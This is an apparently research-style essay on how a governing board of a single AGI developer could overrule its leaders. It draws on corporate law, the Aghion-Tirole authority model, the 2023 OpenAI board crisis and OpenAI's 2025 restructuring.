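# Governing boards for a single AGI developer, and what past boards show about overruling leaders

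## What a governing board does, and what changes when there is only one developer

A governing board is the group of people with final legal authority over an organisation, including the power to appoint and dismiss its chief executive. Companies usually call it the board of directors. Charities often have trustees, and bodies that belong to several governments have governors. Most board members have other jobs and meet a few times a year. Between meetings, the chief executive and other senior managers run the organisation, and they know much more about it than the board does.

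Boards have become a subject in AI policy because several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary, and *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a demanding one: AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people do, and do them more cheaply. Today, if a board fails to restrain its executives, rivals, investors and customers can still restrain them to some extent. If only one organisation, whether private, national or international, were developing the most capable AI (a consolidated AGI project), its board might be the last body with a clear legal right to stop the people in charge.

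### Powers, seats and charters

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, as are many other large American companies. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a company's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". In a company of any size, the board chooses executives, who manage the business under its direction. *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide to its corporate law, lists long-term plans and the hiring and firing of executives among the board's decisions. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), boards of start-ups with venture capital also approve pay, stock options and the budget, and advise on large choices such as selling the company. A few of the biggest transactions also need the stockholders' consent.

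Normally, only the board can dismiss a chief executive. *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) describes a case in which stockholders signed a document to remove their company's chief executive. A Delaware court held that they could not do this, because only the board could hire and fire officers. Stockholders who want a new chief executive therefore have to persuade the board or replace it.

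Stockholders can usually replace the board. They elect the directors, and a majority of the voting shares can remove a director with or without cause (roughly, misconduct or neglect). But some companies stagger their boards, so that only a third or a half of the seats come up for election each year. Stockholders can then remove a director early only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. If one class of shares has the right to elect a particular director, only holders of that class can remove that director without cause. Directors cannot remove one another, as Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains. So if the other directors vote to dismiss a chief executive who also sits on the board, that person can keep the board seat.

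Most of these rules are defaults that a company can change in its charter, the founding legal document that fixes its purpose, its board's powers and how either can be changed. In Delaware, the charter is formally called the certificate of incorporation. It can set the number of directors and their qualifications, let one class of shares elect some of them, give one director more votes than another, or even hand the board's powers to somebody else. A founder who wants lasting control, or a government that wants a veto, usually gets it through such clauses, so the charter is the first thing to read when asking who could stop whom. A corporation without shares, the usual form for a nonprofit, has even more freedom in arranging its management.

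### Duties, and how little the courts enforce them

Directors are fiduciaries. The law firm MoFo (Morrison Foerster) explains to company directors that a fiduciary must act for another person's benefit on everything within the scope of their relationship. In an ordinary company, directors owe this duty to the corporation and its stockholders, and the duty has two parts.

The duty of loyalty forbids directors to put their own interests first, for instance by steering the company into a deal from which they profit. It also requires them to keep the company within the law and its charter. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. A court reviewing a decision will look at how long the directors had, what they read, how critically they read it and whether they took outside advice. But directors breach this duty only if they are grossly negligent, which *The Delaware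 Way* explains as departing drastically from what a careful fiduciary would do. Charters may also excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though never for disloyalty.

The business judgment rule also protects directors. If most of them had no conflicting interest, took due care and acted in good faith, a Delaware court will not second-guess their decision, even if it turned out badly. Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care*, a chapter of a law-school text, gives an example from New York, where courts take a similar approach. The board of American Express gave up a tax benefit worth $80 million in today's money for no convincing gain, and the court absolved the directors. The chapter concludes that courts hardly ever penalise a board unless someone on it was dealing for personal profit.

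The rule protects a board that dismisses a successful chief executive over a safety worry as much as one that hears the worry and does nothing, provided the board acted honestly and with some care. So when a board gives way to its executives, fear of losing in court is unlikely to be the reason, and a lawsuit is unlikely to correct the problem.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's businesses are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less) can sue over that balance, and the people who are supposed to benefit cannot.

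### Formal and real authority

The discussion so far concerns the right to decide. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole call this right formal authority and distinguish it from real authority, which is effective control over what happens. They build a model of the two, and their first example is a board and its management. Their central claim is that whoever has better information often decides, regardless of the rules.

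In the model, a principal (here the board) has formal authority over an agent (the executive). There are several possible projects, which all look alike at first, and each side can put effort into finding out what they are worth. If the board finds out, it picks the project it likes best. Otherwise, it must either accept the executive's recommendation or go without a project.

An example with made-up numbers shows why the board accepts the executive's proposal. Of three possible projects, one is worth 100 to the organisation, one is worth nothing, and one would lose 400. Only the executive knows which is which. The executive would never propose the third, which would be a disaster for both sides, but has private reasons for favouring one of the other two, perhaps prestige or an easier life. There is a 60% chance that the executive's favourite is the project worth 100, and a 40% chance that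 it is the worthless one.

| What the uninformed board does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Picks a project at random | (100 + 0 − 400) ÷ 3 = −100 |
| Refuses everything | 0 |
| Approves the executive's proposal | 0.6 × 100 = 60 |

The board approves. It knows that it will endorse the wrong project four times in ten, and it still has no better move. It could investigate, of course. An inquiry with an even chance of uncovering the truth would raise the expected value from 60 to 80, so if the inquiry costs the directors more than 20 in time and trouble, they do better not to look. In Aghion and Tirole's notation the board's payoff is

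EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where B is the value of the board's preferred project, E the chance that the board learns the truth, e the chance that the executive does, α the degree to which their interests coincide, and g(E) the cost of the board's effort. The example sets B at 100, α at 0.6 and e at 1.

The model is useful because it shows how a board can approve whatever comes before it even when nobody is lazy or corrupt. But the result depends on an assumption that fits AGI badly, that the executive's pet project is at worst a waste. Suppose the second project loses 300 instead of nothing. Approval is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300, or −60, so the uninformed board should refuse. With these odds, it should refuse whenever the potential loss exceeds 150. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge this in a footnote, adding that an ignorant principal can still use formal authority in such a case by withholding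 approval until the agent produces verifiable evidence that rules out the harmful project. This gives real power to a board that fears a catastrophe, but the board must know that a catastrophe is possible and have some idea of how likely it is, and much of what it knows about that will have come from the executive.

Several other results in the paper apply to boards. A principal with too many matters to supervise loses control of each. The more urgent a decision, the shorter the principal's inquiry, and directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually end up approving the annual report for lack of time. When several principals share the benefit of checking, each is tempted to leave it to the others. And when the two sides' interests differ enough, the subordinate does better by keeping the principal uninformed, since a well-informed principal might overrule the subordinate.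 Delaware law does little to counter these problems. Directors are supposed to read critically what managers give them, but the Delaware Code fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the officers' reports.

Aghion and Tirole also consider a looser arrangement, in which the agent acts without asking and the principal can intervene afterwards, though intervening does some harm of its own. The principal then intervenes only when letting the agent's decision stand would do more harm. Dismissing a chief executive is much like this, and the dismissal itself can be very damaging.

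The model assumes that the agent obeys when an informed principal says no. In a real organisation, the staff, investors and suppliers also have to go along, and they may not. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and Fan and Nguyen recount that he was back within five days. A board can therefore fail because it does not know enough to say no, or because it says no and nobody acts on it. Better reporting helps with the first problem but may not help with the second.

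### One developer in place of several

No consolidated AGI project exists today. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over frontier AI, finds no single centre of control in the cross-border chain from computing power to models to applications. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring a joint self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Altman has reportedly floated the idea that leading AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026). Either plan would leave the firms separate, each with its own board.

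Market forces could leave a single developer. Training might become so expensive that the remaining firms merge, or one firm might use AI to speed up its own research until nobody could catch up. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that cost alone is unlikely to leave only one. If the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, two developers can split the market and both cover their costs. Antitrust law is also an obstacle to a merger. The board of a merged firm would presumably be a company board of the kind described above.

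A government could also take the work over. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that this might not require nationalising any companies. Under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, the government could perhaps claim so much computing power that no one else could train a leading model, though lawyers dispute how much the act allows. A national project's charter would most likely be a statute, and the president or Congress would choose the project's board.

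The remaining route is a treaty under which several governments sponsor one project and ban the most advanced training runs outside it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares a US-led version with the alternatives. It judges that a purely national project would probably be the most secure against theft, but would also concentrate a great deal of power, which other states would fear. An international project raises a similar worry, because if it succeeded, it could become powerful relative to any single signatory, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

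By any of these routes, the project would lack checks that an ordinary company's board can rely on without noticing, the most important being competitors. Forethought observes that rival developers have the expertise to spot malpractice and a reason to expose it, and that they give each other some incentive to compete on safety. Competitors are also a source of information for the board, since, as Aghion and Tirole note, a principal learns a good deal from the experience of other firms. When an executive tells the directors of an AI company today that a safety test is impractical, they can find out whether another laboratory runs it, but a sole developer's directors would have no other laboratory to compare with.

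The threat of a hostile takeover is another check on managers. When managers run a listed company badly, its share price tends to fall, and a bidder can buy the shares, replace the board and dismiss the managers. Founders who hold most of a company's votes can already block this. A state or treaty project would have no shares for a bidder to buy, and a private company with a monopoly on AGI would probably cost more than any bidder could raise.

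Customers can also leave a company that treats them badly or sells them something unsafe, and the chief executive then has to answer for the lost revenue. If there were only one developer, customers who left would have to go without the product. The developer's charter might require it to sell access widely and on fair terms, but Forethought objects that such promises would be easier to break, because keeping them would be a matter of policy and no longer of competitive survival.

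Courts and governments would remain, at least at first, but a private or national project would probably work so closely with the government that neither could independently check the other. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that, if AI progress accelerated sharply enough, the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government. That is speculative, but even a project that gained less power than that would be a problem for its board, because the board's power to dismiss anyone ultimately depends on someone carrying out a court order.

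Consolidation would make it easier for a board to pause development. A company that pauses today loses its lead to rivals, and any executive who wants to continue can use that as an argument. A sole developer could stop for some months with much less risk of being overtaken, which Forethought considers a main advantage of an international project. That advantage would be smaller if a country such as China ran its own project outside the arrangement.

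Researchers have published several designs for a single developer's board, and most would let the board halt the work, but none of these designs has ever been put into practice. The nearest evidence on when a board can overrule a leader who refuses to yield comes from boards, trustees and public commissions that tried to control other powerful organisations, usually with more outside help than a sole AGI developer's board could expect.

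## OpenAI in November 2023: a board dismissed its chief executive and lost

On paper, OpenAI's directors were in a strong position in 2023. They ran a nonprofit that controlled the business beneath it, no stockholder could vote them out, and they had no duty to make money for investors.

Fan and Nguyen set out the structure as OpenAI then described it. The nonprofit, OpenAI Inc., owned the company that managed the for-profit business. Its directors had to use their powers to further the mission of safe AGI that benefits humanity, and OpenAI stated that the main beneficiary was humanity, not its investors. The business was a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit and the nonprofit would own the rest. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board. Its licences did not cover AGI, and the board would decide when OpenAI had built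 it.

The cap still allowed large profits. According to a court filing by OpenAI's opponents, quoted in Heath (2026), *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, Microsoft could earn up to $60 billion on its $10 billion investment of 2023, and that ceiling rose by 20% a year. Until the outside investors had received their returns, Microsoft would take 49% of OpenAI's profits and the nonprofit would get 2%.

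The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chairman of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three independent directors held no equity. They were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The independent directors would have a majority if Sutskever sided with them.

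### What the directors had against Altman

Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused it of abandoning its charitable purpose. Most of the people involved testified under oath before a jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). They had personal stakes in the dispute. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats, Altman had a job and a reputation to protect, and Sutskever testified that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which he thought was probably paying his lawyers.

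Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being told things. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) also report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of warning.

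ChatGPT was one of six episodes that McCauley, in the deposition Heath quotes, agreed had contributed to the dismissal. Four of the others had to do with safety:

- Altman had assured the board that an internal safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
- A test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without a safety review, and Altman had not disclosed it.
- Altman had said that OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, a later model.
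- The search for a new director with expertise in AI safety had stalled, and Toner thought Altman was dragging his feet.

The sixth was personal. McCauley believed that Altman had falsely quoted her as saying that Toner should leave the board.

Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, supported part of this. She testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board, and when asked, she said she did not believe he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Altman told the jury that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about "the misunderstandings" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*).

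The directors were also fighting over who should sit on the board. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo had a conflict of interest and should step down. Toner thought this was a pretext, since the board had recently agreed on a test for unacceptable conflicts and D'Angelo had none by that test. She thought Altman and Brockman wanted him gone because he had become a more active director. The board considered four AI safety researchers as new members, while Altman generally proposed people from commercial start-ups, and the two sides deadlocked.

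In October, Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. Sutskever testified that he discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and that at one point he supported her leaving. Willison (2023) quotes the writer Gwern's argument that expelling her would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to pick new directors and so control the board permanently. Five directors would have remained, so Altman and Brockman would have needed Sutskever's vote for a majority, which they may have had for a while.

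Sutskever instead turned against Altman. He testified that he had been considering Altman's dismissal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until several directors left and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam". When the independent directors asked him for evidence, he wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He testified that he wanted the directors to know this, and that he thought the right response was termination. He sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

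The memo relied heavily on Murati, who supplied most or all of the screenshots and several of the stories. Sutskever repeated her account of how Altman had left an earlier job, which she had heard from another executive, without asking that executive about it. He also did not speak to the lawyer whose advice on GPT-4 Turbo Altman had supposedly misreported. When OpenAI's attorney asked why he had not approached the people the memo named, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters, but had come across no new facts that changed his mind about the GPT-4 Turbo episode.

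### Five days

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI announced that Altman was leaving. The four directors other than Altman and Brockman had made the decision at a meeting without Brockman. They also removed Brockman as chairman and wanted him to stay as president, but he resigned the same day. In its public statement (OpenAI, 2023), the board gave one reason, that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and no examples. Murati, the only senior manager who had known beforehand, became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision about a minute before everyone else.

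Microsoft at first accepted the change, saying it "remains committed to Mira and their team" (O'Brien, 2023). But opposition inside OpenAI grew quickly. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

The executives met the board and warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled that Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her position was legally serious, since the directors owed their duty to the mission and the company was only a means to it. *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, by three governance lawyers on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, treats it as an open question. Sutskever thought she could be right in some extreme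 circumstances, but not in these. Her reply was also unlikely to win over executives who were deciding whether to quit.

Murati then withdrew her support. Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a summary of the former directors' testimony, describes an executive team threatening to resign and an interim chief executive no longer willing to serve. This led the board to consider riskier options, including merging with Anthropic and letting its chief executive, Dario Amodei, run both companies.

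Witnesses disagree about these talks. Sutskever testified that Anthropic made the proposal over the weekend, but he did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic first or Anthropic had approached her. The board held a call with Anthropic's leaders, who were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the idea was dropped almost at once. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about it and remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner publicly called part of this false, and Marketing AI Institute quotes her denying that she had made the call happen and disputing his recollection of the other directors' views. In her own testimony, which AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"* quotes, she called Amodei's appointment "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Both therefore accept that the board discussed the proposal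 with Anthropic, but their conflicting accounts leave unsettled who began the talks and how keen the other directors were.

By Saturday the press was reporting that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted Altman back, but the two sides could not agree on who should sit on the board if he returned. On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming service Twitch. Murati spent that night texting Altman, and The Verge (2026) counted 78 messages between them in 14 hours. Altman told her that D'Angelo was trying to get the directors to agree on a new board, and that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had already told D'Angelo it would not work. At about half past two in the morning he asked whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Directionally very bad."

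On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. That day nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter to the board, threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. The number of signatures eventually passed 750, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, so the usual staff figure of about 700 must have been somewhat low.

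On Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chairman. At the trial, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman on his conditions for returning, which had included the old board's removal and Nadella's approval of the new one. McCauley had doubts about Taylor's independence. Altman had proposed him for the board before the crisis, the staff letter had asked for him by name, and she recalled that Taylor himself had mentioned how long he and Altman had known each other.

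### What the outside review concluded

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings, but not the report.

WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The public statement of November 17 had accurately described the decision and the reasons for it. The directors dismissed Altman because trust between him and them had broken down. They believed the dismissal would ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. They had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer. Taylor told reporters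 that the old directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). The new board declared full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat.

WilmerHale also concluded that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. This seems to contradict McCauley, since three of her six episodes involve safety reviews. Both accounts can be right if the directors thought Altman was misleading them about whether safety checks had been done, but did not think any particular model was dangerous. Being misled about safety checks is also a safety concern for a board that depends on its chief executive for information, though WilmerHale's summary classes it as one of trust.

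The review's obvious weakness is that the directors who commissioned it held their seats because the old board had lost, and they alone chose what to publish. Zilis testified that the firm had not shared with the public what really happened. But Sutskever's deposition supports the summary's account of the dismissal process. He called the process "rushed" and said this was because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters.

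### What staff and Microsoft could threaten

Employees could not vote on the dismissal, and neither could Microsoft. They prevailed because of what each could take away.

Money was the most immediate matter for the staff. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* notes that the dismissal coincided with a tender offer, which lets employees sell shares to investors at a set price. If the company had collapsed, the sale would presumably have ended and the shares would have lost most of their value. Heath reports a text message from that week in which OpenAI's chief operating officer put the cost of paying employees for their equity at $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's shares. With 700 to 800 employees, the lower figure averages more than $30 million each, though the real distribution was surely very uneven. Sutskever, whose vested stake was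 apparently worth $4 billion, denied that he had worried about losing it.

The shares gave employees a reason to want Altman back, but they should also have discouraged employees from resigning in protest, since anyone who left might lose a fortune. Microsoft made the threat to resign more believable by assuring all OpenAI employees that it had jobs for them. Nadella testified that he made the offer to keep OpenAI from collapsing entirely and Microsoft from losing its investment. The estimate of $25 billion or $29 billion came up in an exchange with him and Altman while Microsoft was discussing hiring most of the team, so they were evidently working out how much it would cost to compensate people for moving. Microsoft didn't have to pay anything, because the threat worked before anyone carried it out.

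Microsoft also supplied the computing power on which OpenAI trained and ran its models. Much of its investment took the form of cloud computing to be used over time, and OpenAI had reportedly received only a fraction of the latest $10 billion when the board dismissed Altman. Nobody has testified that Microsoft threatened to cut OpenAI off, but a threat was hardly necessary, because any director could see that the board would have nothing left to govern if the company lost its staff or its computers.

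Finally, Microsoft had a right to the technology. According to the filing Heath quotes, its 2023 contract covered everything OpenAI had developed or would develop during the agreement, except AGI, and let Microsoft place up to 20 of its own employees at OpenAI. A team that moved to Microsoft would not have had to start again. Zilis recalled Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she found terrifying. The exception for AGI was of little use to the board in 2023, because it could not plausibly have declared that OpenAI's existing models were AGI.

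These advantages reinforced each other. Microsoft's computers and its rights to the models made its jobs more attractive, and hiring the people who knew how to improve the models would have made those rights more valuable. The directors therefore could not slow the work down by holding to their decision. They would have kept legal control of a company with almost no staff while the same people continued the work at Microsoft, under a board with no duty to humanity.

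### Why the board lost

Perhaps the directors were wrong to dismiss Altman, and everyone else saw it. Murati's testimony is the best evidence for this view. She said that Altman created chaos and sometimes deceived her, but also that she wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). If someone who knew the complaints firsthand thought he should stay, the board may have overreacted.

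But WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct did not "mandate" removal, which still left directors room to think removal wise, and several people have since testified under oath to that conduct. David Schizer, a nonprofit expert paid by Musk's side to testify, told the jury that if Altman had released a model without a required safety review and falsely denied that it needed one, no board could accept this, even if the model proved safe. Altman disputes that he deceived anyone. Even if the board was wrong to dismiss him, that does not explain why the dismissal failed. Sutskever and Murati knew the evidence when they signed the letter, but Sutskever testified that he had shown the memo to nobody else at OpenAI before sending it to the directors, so most of the other employees who signed probably could not judge the evidence. Many had worked with Altman for years and may have had good reason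 to trust him, but a lawful decision normally stands even if the staff disagree.

If the directors were unsure of their case, they could have taken a milder step first, such as demanding written answers from Altman, requiring safety approvals to come to them directly, or telling him they would fire him if he made another misleading statement. But any of these would have warned Altman, who, by Toner's account, had already tried to get one critical director off the board.

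The case that the board lost through poor process is much stronger. As far as Sutskever knew, the directors did not interview the people whose experiences the memo described. They gave the public one sentence of explanation. They depended on Murati to hold the company together without making sure that she would. Toner said in her deposition that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and did not realise "that she was the wind", according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Murati blamed the board, which she thought had not followed a process people could trust. Whoever was right, directors who need one executive's support for a dismissal should find out beforehand whether that executive will defend it in public.

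The timing supports this explanation. On Friday Microsoft was prepared to work with Murati, and it hired Altman only after her position had collapsed. Sutskever had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. With a few more weeks, the board could have had an outside lawyer take statements from witnesses, chosen a successor who would stay, prepared an account of its reasons and scheduled the announcement for after the share sale. It could also have told Nadella before acting, though he might then have warned Altman.

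The directors believed they could act only in secret. Sutskever thought Altman would stop the discussions if he learned of them, and a single change in the board's membership could have ended their majority. The board therefore needed to make most of the useful preparations long before November, when nobody was planning a dismissal. It could have hired its own lawyer, given staff a way to report problems to directors without going through the chief executive, and agreed on an emergency successor. The new board set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline in March 2024. A hotline might have given the old board more to rely on than Murati's word.

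The third explanation is that the structure gave the directors the legal right to dismiss Altman but not the real authority to make the dismissal last. Even a well-prepared board would have faced Microsoft's contracts and the employees' shares. Altman has said something similar. At the trial, Musk's lawyer played a clip from a 2024 podcast in which Altman granted that the board had the legal ability to fire him, but said that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this "its own kind of governance failure". Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyer, he added that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. This is correct, but rehiring him and appointing successors were also the legal steps by which the board gave in.

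Fan and Nguyen likewise argue that the board lacked strong means of enforcing its decisions against a dominant chief executive. The board owed its duties to humanity, which could neither replace directors who betrayed it, as a founder with a majority of votes can, nor sue them, as a stockholder can. When employees and investors opposed the directors, no organised group with bargaining power supported them. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports Toner's account of pressure from a company lawyer, who she said used an "intimidation" tactic during the crisis.

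The directors could have changed some of this, but only years earlier. D'Angelo and McCauley had joined in 2018, before Microsoft's first investment. The board could have insisted on a second supplier of computing power, on a licence that lapsed if Microsoft hired away much of the staff, or on pay that depended less on the share price. Microsoft might have refused, and OpenAI would have had to raise money more slowly or on worse terms, perhaps falling behind its rivals. OpenAI had in effect given up some of the board's power to say no in 2023 in exchange for the earlier investments, whether or not anyone noticed at the time.

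Structure and process together explain the board's defeat better than either does alone. The contracts and shares made a revolt possible, and the directors' haste made it nearly unanimous. A better-run dismissal might have left a third of the employees undecided and Murati in charge, and Microsoft might then have preferred to keep working with OpenAI rather than organize a rescue. It is hard to be confident about this because no such dismissal was tried. Toner and McCauley drew a more pessimistic lesson. They argued in a 2024 Economist article, described in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024), that a company's self-governance would not protect the public without regulation. McCauley repeated the point at the trial, where she called it "very suboptimal" to leave such decisions to one chief executive, as MEXC reported.

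In a consolidated AGI project, employees' threat to resign would lose much of its force, because no other organisation would have the right to build the most capable AI and they could not continue the work elsewhere. They could still refuse to work, and the board would have no rival laboratory from which to hire replacements. The directors would then have to decide whether to accept a halt to the project. They might want one if they had dismissed the chief executive for refusing to stop development.

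## OpenAI's restructuring: what attorneys general and a court could enforce

The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 owed their duty to humanity, which had no vote and could not sue. But OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware charity, and Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity exists to benefit, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). This role gave the attorney general bargaining power when OpenAI tried to remove the nonprofit from control a year after Altman's dismissal.

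### Why two states could bargain with OpenAI

A charity's directors hold its assets for the purpose in its charter and cannot give them away to investors. Since a charity has no owners to object, states leave enforcement to their attorneys general. California's statute also gives its attorney general this role for charities incorporated elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI therefore had to satisfy both Kathy Jennings in Delaware and Rob Bonta in California, and either could have gone to court to stop the restructuring.

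In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business, which was the nonprofit's most important asset. A public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would own a minority of the shares and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan whose signatories included the former OpenAI employee Page Hedley, compares the plan with the eventual outcome in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

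The attorneys general had their own reason to resist any weakening of the nonprofit's board. In a May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain reminded them that their authority extended only to that board, so they would lose any power over the company that the board lost. A state's charity regulator could not use this authority to influence a company that no charity controls or a project run by the federal government.

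Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. In May 2025, after pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. On October 28, 2025, it completed what it calls a recapitalisation, which replaced capped-profit interests with ordinary shares. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

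| | Before | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Managed it directly | Only a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints and can remove the company's directors; approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No separate right to do so |
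| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

How well the attorneys general did depends on whether the outcome is compared with OpenAI's December 2024 plan or its 2023 structure. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta's office took credit for concessions ensuring that charitable assets serve their intended purpose. That claim is reasonable when the outcome is compared with the December 2024 plan, and even Not For Private Gain calls the result a substantial improvement. But the nonprofit gave up a good deal of what it had in 2023. For example, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI, so a future board could not keep a model from Microsoft by declaring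 it to be AGI.

### What OpenAI promised

Bonta and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding, and Jennings attached nearly the same conditions to a statement that Delaware did not object. Under the memorandum (California Attorney General, 2025), the nonprofit holds a special class of shares with the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a right to remove them. The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, to sell itself or, with some exceptions, to create other shares that vote on directors. But the nonprofit's board may give up the special shares, and with them its control of the company, unless an attorney general can persuade a court that doing so would breach the board's duties.

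On safety and security, the company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission and ignore stockholders' financial interests, instead of balancing interests as they usually would. This rule covers every decision of the Safety and Security Committee. It does not explicitly cover lobbying, an omission that Not For Private Gain criticizes because profit and mission could easily conflict there. The rule probably does more to protect cautious directors than to restrain bold ones. A director who votes to hold back a profitable model need not fear a stockholder lawsuit over that vote, but one who votes to release it can say, perhaps sincerely, that the release serves the mission.

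The Safety and Security Committee is part of the nonprofit's board. It reviews safety practices in the development and deployment of models, and it can order safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI also agreed to give the committee, by contract, "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The details are in a board resolution of September 2024 that OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain complained that the powers were "under-defined". The complaint is fair, because the published terms clearly cover releases but leave it uncertain whether the committee could stop a training run or the company's internal use of a model. The committee would need those powers to restrain executives who were determined to go on developing AGI.

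The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety. A second nonprofit director also had to be off the company's board within a year.

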